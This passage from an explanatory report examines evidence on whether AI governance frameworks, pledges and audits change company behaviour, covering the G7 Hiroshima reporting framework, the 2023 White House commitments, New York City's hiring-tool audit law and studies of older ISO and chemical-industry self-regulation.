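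The G7 countries have a common questionnaire for developers of advanced AI, the Hiroshima reporting framework, which the OECD launched in February 2025. Organisations use it to explain how they apply the G7's voluntary code of conduct. The questions cover how they identify risks, secure their systems, report on their models and govern themselves. About twenty organisations took part in the first round, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and several Japanese companies. The OECD publishes the answers so that anyone can compare them.

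The OECD does not audit the answers, so they remain first-party evidence. A developer can describe its testing in general terms and leave out a bad result, and one that reports its weaknesses candidly may look worse than a competitor that presents itself more skillfully. The framework would be more useful if developers identified the record behind each answer and said whether an outsider had examined it. A customer in any of these countries could then ask for the same record.

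## Do companies that adopt frameworks or pledges behave differently?

A company can fill in the G7's questionnaire, earn an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and mention the NIST AI RMF on its website without changing how it tests its software. Many companies probably change something, but to find out how much, researchers have to compare what companies do with what they would have done anyway.

### What a good study would need

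Studies of whether adoption changes behaviour have to measure something other than paperwork. Nearly every company that adopts a framework writes policies, so a study that counts policies will find that adoption "works" even if nobody reads them. For companies that sell ranking tools, a better measure would be the share of releases that had no bias test, or the selection ratios that an outsider finds. Surveys that ask companies whether they "use" a framework don't measure either of these.

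The study also needs to compare the change among adopters with the change among similar companies that did not adopt. Suppose one group of companies skipped the bias test for 20% of their releases before certification and 12% after, while companies that were never certified went from 35% to 30% over the same period. The certified companies improved by 8 percentage points and the others by 5, so certification explains only about 3 points of the final 18-point gap. The other 15 points existed before any company was certified.

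Companies choose whether to adopt a framework or pledge, and the ones that do may already be more careful. This selection problem can also work the other way, if companies with a bad record adopt one to repair their reputation. Some comparisons of adopters and non-adopters deal with the problem better than others.

| Comparison | What it deals with | What could still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Adopters and non-adopters at one date | Very little | The adopters may have been better all along |
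| The same companies before and after adoption | Lasting differences between companies | The whole industry may have improved |
| Changes at adopters and at similar non-adopters | Lasting differences and industry-wide trends | A new manager may have brought in both the certificate and better testing |
| Companies that a random draw offers free certification, and the rest | Nearly all differences between the groups | Too few companies may accept the offer |

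Researchers can estimate the effect of certification by offering it to randomly chosen companies, since few companies would let a researcher decide whether they get certified. Suppose 60% of the companies with the offer get certified, compared with 10% of the rest, and the share of tests skipped is 2 percentage points lower on average among companies with the offer. The offer led half of the companies that received it to get certified (60% − 10%), so the effect on those companies is about 4 points (2 ÷ 0.5). The Gujarat experiment also used a random draw, but it tested rules for auditors, not the adoption of a standard.

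The NIST AI RMF is hard to study in any of these ways. NIST keeps no list of adopters, and a company that follows only three of the framework's suggestions can call itself an adopter. ISO/IEC 42001 is easier to study because each certificate has a date and a scope, but the standard is still quite new. Kim and colleagues had to assume that better process leads to better outcomes. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reviews AI policy more broadly and finds little evidence on how well voluntary or mandatory approaches work, because most of the policies were so new. It mentions earlier work that scored companies against NIST's framework, but such a score can't show what a company would have done without the framework.

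### The White House commitments of 2023

Wang and colleagues studied the eight voluntary commitments that fifteen AI companies made to the White House in 2023 and that Apple joined in July 2024. The companies pledged to have simulated attackers test their systems, share information about risks, protect model weights (the files of learned values that make up a model), reward outsiders who report flaws, mark AI-generated content, report publicly, research risks to society, and work on society's greatest challenges.

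The researchers broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. They searched for evidence in what the companies had published up to the end of 2024. Two of the researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on about 76%. The whole team settled the rest by discussion. Much of the disagreement came from the wording of the commitments, since two careful readers can differ on whether a company is "advancing privacy".

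The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, then Anthropic at 80%. Apple scored lowest at 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Companies did worst on the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but the company scores it describes fit the lower figure. They did next worst on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, averaging 34%. This is odd, because a company that offers such rewards has good reason to advertise them.

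The highest average score, 92% for marking AI-generated content, is inflated because half the companies made no audio or images and so passed those indicators automatically. The eight that did make audio or images averaged 84%.

These scores measure what companies disclose, which can differ from what they do. If two developers protect their model weights equally well, but one publishes a description and the other stays silent to avoid helping thieves, only the first earns points. The scores can also be too generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, even though end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Wang and colleagues acknowledge both problems. Apart from the commitment to public reporting, the companies hadn't promised to publish what they did, so a low score doesn't prove that a company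 broke its word.

The scores also can't show whether the pledge changed anything, since the study has no scores from before 2023 and none for companies that didn't sign. They do suggest selection, though. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed two months later. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish documents, so the researchers suspect that the first group's practices already fitted the commitments better. They recommend that signatories report within about six months on what they did for each commitment and what they changed because of it. The 2026 accord doesn't require a public report either.

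### New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City made evidence compulsory but left employers a lot of discretion. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required an employer that uses certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor calculate selection rates by sex and ethnic group every year. The employer must publish a summary and tell applicants about the tool, but it doesn't have to reach any particular ratio between the groups' selection rates.

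The employer also decides for itself whether the law applies. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The shop chain would need an audit if it gave the ranking 60% of the weight and a recruiter's opinion 40%, but not if it swapped the two weights, even though the software would be the same.

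For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), the first large study of the law, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023, soon after the law took effect. They spent up to half an hour on each employer, searching as a determined job seeker might. The researchers could confirm 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, they could confirm 14 reports and 12 notices.

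The study found no published audit for about 95% of employers, but it can't show how many of them broke the law. An employer without a published audit might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool isn't covered, or might be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider can count only the employers that comply. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up email, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

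The law changed some behaviour, though not always as the city hoped. One employer that replied uses automated tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) describes other employers that avoided the tools even though nobody was enforcing the law. Whether applicants gained depends on how fair the recruiters who replaced the software were, which the law doesn't require anyone to measure.

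Employers also seem to have published selectively. Only 9 of the 386 ratios in the reports that Wright and colleagues found were below 0.80, the threshold set by the four-fifths rule. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below it, and several of the auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it. An employer's lawyer might well recommend not publishing, because the fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, whereas a published ratio of 0.7 could become evidence in a discrimination lawsuit.

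In a later study, *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours collecting every published audit they could find up to November 2024. Their collection was larger, with 116 audits in 44 reports, and 53% of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.80. This is compatible with the earlier result of 9 ratios in 386 below 0.80, because an audit can contain dozens of ratios for different combinations of sex and ethnic group. If each of 30 ratios had a 2.3% chance of being below 0.80, independently of the others, about half of all audits would include at least one.

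Missing data make even the good ratios doubtful. In 83% of the audits, the tool had assessed some applicants whose sex or ethnicity the auditor didn't know. In the earlier test of the ranking tool, for example, the tool selected 48 of 200 women and 120 of 400 men, a ratio of 0.80. Suppose it had also assessed 100 applicants of unknown sex, all of them women. If it had rejected them all, it would have selected 48 of 300 women, or 16%, and the ratio would be 0.53. If it had selected them all, the women's rate would be 49% and the ratio 1.64.

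Gerchick and colleagues calculated limits of this kind for the published audits and found that, in close to the worst case, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.80. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants resembled the known ones, the share fell to 28%.

Some of the audits had little to do with the employer that published them. The law lets employers pool data with other users of the same tool, so readers often couldn't tell how many applicants had applied to that employer. When real data was insufficient, auditors could use test data, and one audit used scores from a random number generator. The researchers could find follow-up reports from 2024 for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023.

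### Who enforced the hiring law?

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144. In June 2025, its commissioner at the time, Vilda Vera Mayuga, told the city council that the department was not expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). She also said it had received few complaints and was taking an "education-first approach".

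Auditors from the New York State Comptroller's office then examined how the department had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. Their December 2025 report called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The auditors phoned the city's 311 helpline posing as applicants with complaints, and 75% of their calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The small number of complaints was therefore poor evidence of compliance.

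The state's auditors also repeated some of the department's work, much as the second teams did in Gujarat. The department had reviewed 32 companies that had published audits and found one problem. The state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, involving issues such as the independence of the companies' auditors, the data and the method. The department had made little use of its own investigation procedures or the city's technology experts.

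The department promised to adopt 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to handle complaints better, review audits more thoroughly and ask employers to demonstrate their tools. But it declined to look for violations that nobody had complained about, or to find out why there were so few complaints. Timko and Schmidt still expect stronger enforcement. They work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and would benefit if enforcement increased.

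Since the Comptroller's report came out, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, has become the department's commissioner, and the mayor has given the department more money, more staff and a research division. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's November advice to clients, names automated decision-making as one of Levine's early priorities and tells companies to list their hiring tools. Levine may also reconsider the refusal to look for violations, which predates his appointment. But more staff won't solve the basic problem unless they also check employers' claims that the law doesn't apply to them.

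The City of New York may eventually have better information, because its *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic tools and automated hiring tools affect employees. To learn whether the audits made hiring fairer, the researchers would also need data on rejected applicants, preferably from before 2023.

### What older management standards changed

ISO/IEC 42001 has the same basic design as ISO's quality and environmental standards, which researchers have had decades to study. Those studies also use measured outcomes, such as pollution and injuries, that AI research mostly lacks.

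ISO 14001, the environmental standard, sets no limit on emissions. In *Covenants with Weak Swords*, Potoski and Prakash (2005) examined more than 3,000 US facilities large enough to count as major sources of air pollution under federal law. Certified facilities reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones, even after the researchers controlled for each facility's past emissions and legal compliance record. In a companion study of about 3,700 facilities, *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), they found that certified facilities also complied better with air pollution rules.

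Potoski and Prakash tried to account for selection by modelling which facilities were likely to join and adjusting their estimate of certification's effect accordingly. This is better than a simple comparison, but the result depends on the model. If the facilities that joined had also just hired better managers and the data didn't show it, the estimated effect of certification would include the managers' improvements. The emissions figures are also mostly the facilities' own estimates, which they report to the government by law.

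Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, studied the ISO 9001 quality standard at nearly 1,000 companies in California. They matched each company that adopted the standard with similar companies that had not adopted it, and compared what happened afterwards. The adopters were much less likely to go out of business. Among the survivors, sales and employment grew more at the adopters, by roughly a tenth, and average pay also rose more. Relative to the other companies, injuries fell slightly at the adopters, but the total cost of injuries did not fall.

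Higher sales don't necessarily mean better products. Many customers buy only from certified suppliers, so a company could gain those customers by getting certified without improving anything. Injuries are a better test of conduct, and the effect on injuries was small. But ISO 9001 is about the quality of what a company sells, so a large effect on factory safety would be surprising.

A workplace safety standard, OHSAS 18001, had a clearer effect. *Do Safety Management System Standards Indicate Safer Operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) combined certifiers' records with US government data on injuries. It found that workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries, and that certification then reduced injuries and illnesses by about 20%. Employers report the injury counts themselves, so some of the reduction could in principle be due to worse record-keeping. Even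 so, no other study described here does as well at separating the effect of certification from the tendency of safer workplaces to seek it. A similar study of ISO/IEC 42001 would need a count of AI failures that companies define and report in the same way, which doesn't exist yet.

### A pledge that nobody checked

All three of those standards require an outside certifier. The US chemical industry's Responsible Care programme required members of the industry's main trade association to commit to codes of good practice on safety and pollution, but for more than a decade after it began, it did not require outsiders to verify members' compliance.

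King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, followed chemical companies from 1987 to 1996 and found that members of Responsible Care, the industry's voluntary program, reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and found that plants whose owners took part in the program had about 16% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants whose owners did not.

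The promise to be careful is unlikely in itself to have made Responsible Care members pollute more. But membership may have protected a company's reputation whatever it did, which gave members less reason to spend money on improvements. The association later made independent certification compulsory. Brundage and colleagues may have had cases like this in mind when they wrote that letting companies assess themselves has "a checkered track record in many industries". The 2023 White House commitments look more like the early Responsible Care programme than like ISO 14001.

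### Why some auditors find more violations

If certification works partly because outsiders check, the quality of the checking should matter. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed nearly 17,000 audits of factories that supply international brands. The auditors were looking for violations of the brands' codes of conduct, such as excessive working hours or blocked fire exits. They reported fewer violations when:

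- one of them had audited the same factory before
- the team had less experience or training
- the team was all male
- the factory paid for the audit instead of the brand

A factory with fewer reported violations may actually have fewer violations. It may have fixed its problems after an earlier audit, and a brand may pay for audits of the suppliers it worries about most. The researchers controlled statistically for many such differences but, unlike Duflo and colleagues in Gujarat, couldn't assign auditors at random. The two studies had similar findings about payment, which makes it more likely that the effect is real.

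The result about returning auditors is hard to act on in AI, because a new auditor has so much to learn about each company. A certifier could keep the same lead auditor for continuity and replace the others each year, so that someone always sees the records for the first time.

This research also complicates any future study of ISO/IEC 42001, because the obvious measure of behaviour, the number of nonconformities auditors find, can also depend on the auditor. If a company has two nonconformities and its careless competitor has one, the competitor may just have had a less experienced auditor. A fall in nonconformities over three years could mean that a company improved, or that the auditors got used to it. Researchers would do better to use a measure the auditor doesn't control, such as an independent bias test.

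### Does adoption improve companies, or do better companies adopt?

Companies that already behave better are probably more likely to adopt a standard, and adopting it probably improves their behavior further. The workplace safety study found both effects. The size of the improvement seems to depend on whether an outsider checks and on how closely the standard's subject matches the outcome researchers measure. Certification to a safety standard reduced injuries by a fifth, but certification to a quality standard barely affected them. By that logic, ISO/IEC 42001 is more likely to improve what its auditors look at, such as whether somebody tests each release, than the selection ratio.

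AI standards may change companies' behavior less than the older standards did. Potoski and Prakash studied facilities that already faced legal limits on pollution and government inspections. A certified factory's management system helped it avoid trouble with regulators over rising emissions. Many AI products face no such legal limits. However, a factory may need expensive equipment to cut its emissions, while a software company can sometimes correct a biased ranking by removing one factor from a formula, once it knows about the problem.

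The distinction matters less to a buyer than to a government. As in the signalling example, a certificate can help the shop chain find a careful company even if certification didn't make that company more careful. A government that wants all companies to be careful can't rely on certificates that only identify the ones that already are. If selection explains most of the difference, forcing the careless competitor to get certified will do little to make it more careful.
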